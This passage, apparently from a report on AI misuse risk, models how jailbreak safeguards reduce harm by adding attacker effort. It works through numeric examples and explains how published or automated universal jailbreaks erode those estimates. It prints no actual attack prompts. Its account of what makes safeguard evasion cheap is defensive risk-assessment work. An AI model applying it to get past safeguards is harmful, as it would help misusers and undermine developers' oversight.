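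where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, and T is the time an attacker is willing to spend. The chance of success after that much time is p(T), and E stands for the average over attackers. The developer calculates the damage with and without the AI assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

Safeguards lower the risk by making every stage take longer. Suppose an attack requires 200 answers and an attacker can use five a day, so the attack takes 40 days with an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the total is 100. Of 20 people who try each year, perhaps six would persist for 40 days but only one for 100. The safeguards then prevent five of the six from getting all the answers they need.

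The calculation needs evidence that no jailbreak test can provide, such as how long people with harmful intentions keep trying. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and suggest choosing cautious values. They also assume that testers are more skilled than the novices they represent, and that attackers ask for the same things in the same order as they would without safeguards. The argument is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, because even a brief gap in the safeguards matters.

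### When an attack becomes public or automatic

Effort estimates usually measure the effort needed to discover an attack. Once someone publishes it, other attackers need only the effort to use it. For example, in the UK AI Security Institute's two results for biological misuse, the 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour attack required a new method. If someone published the new method, the next attacker might need only minutes to get past the same safeguards.

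In the 200-answer example, suppose a published jailbreak cuts the time spent on evasion from 60 days to two. The attack now takes 42 days, and nearly all of the six people who would persist for 40 days can finish it. The developer's estimate of 60 days was correct when the testers made it, but it is now too high.

The first discovery may also come sooner than an estimate for one person suggests. If a universal jailbreak takes one person an average of 100 hours and 1,000 people search independently, the first will succeed after about six minutes on average, assuming each has the same chance of success at every moment. In practice, the search would take longer because people need time to learn the system and often repeat each other's ideas. But 100 hours of work is little protection for a product with millions of users if even a small share of them look for jailbreaks and post what they find.

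Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks scores each one partly on how easily an attacker can obtain it. A public technique gets the highest score on this measure, while one that took months of specialist work and remains confidential can get zero. A jailbreak can therefore be rated more severe after it is published, even if the model hasn't changed.

Clymer and colleagues account for newly published jailbreaks by continuing the tests after release. Their testers can search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on illegal markets, so the estimated effort needed to get past the safeguards falls when an attack becomes available. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

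One simulation tested whether a month is enough by having a universal jailbreak suddenly make the safeguards useless. With the example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because each attempt to cause harm takes weeks or longer. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try. If publicity brought in many new attackers, the developer would have less time. The delay would also offer little protection against harms that take only a few days to carry out.

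Automation can make an estimate outdated even if nobody publishes a working jailbreak. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool can replace expert hours with computing time, so estimates of the expert effort needed, if based on human testers, may be far too high.

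Publication and automation also help developers, who can search for attacks themselves, but they can fix the ones they find only while they control the system. The UK AI Security Institute notes that nobody can patch a jailbreak in model weights that people have already downloaded, so a published attack keeps working on those copies.
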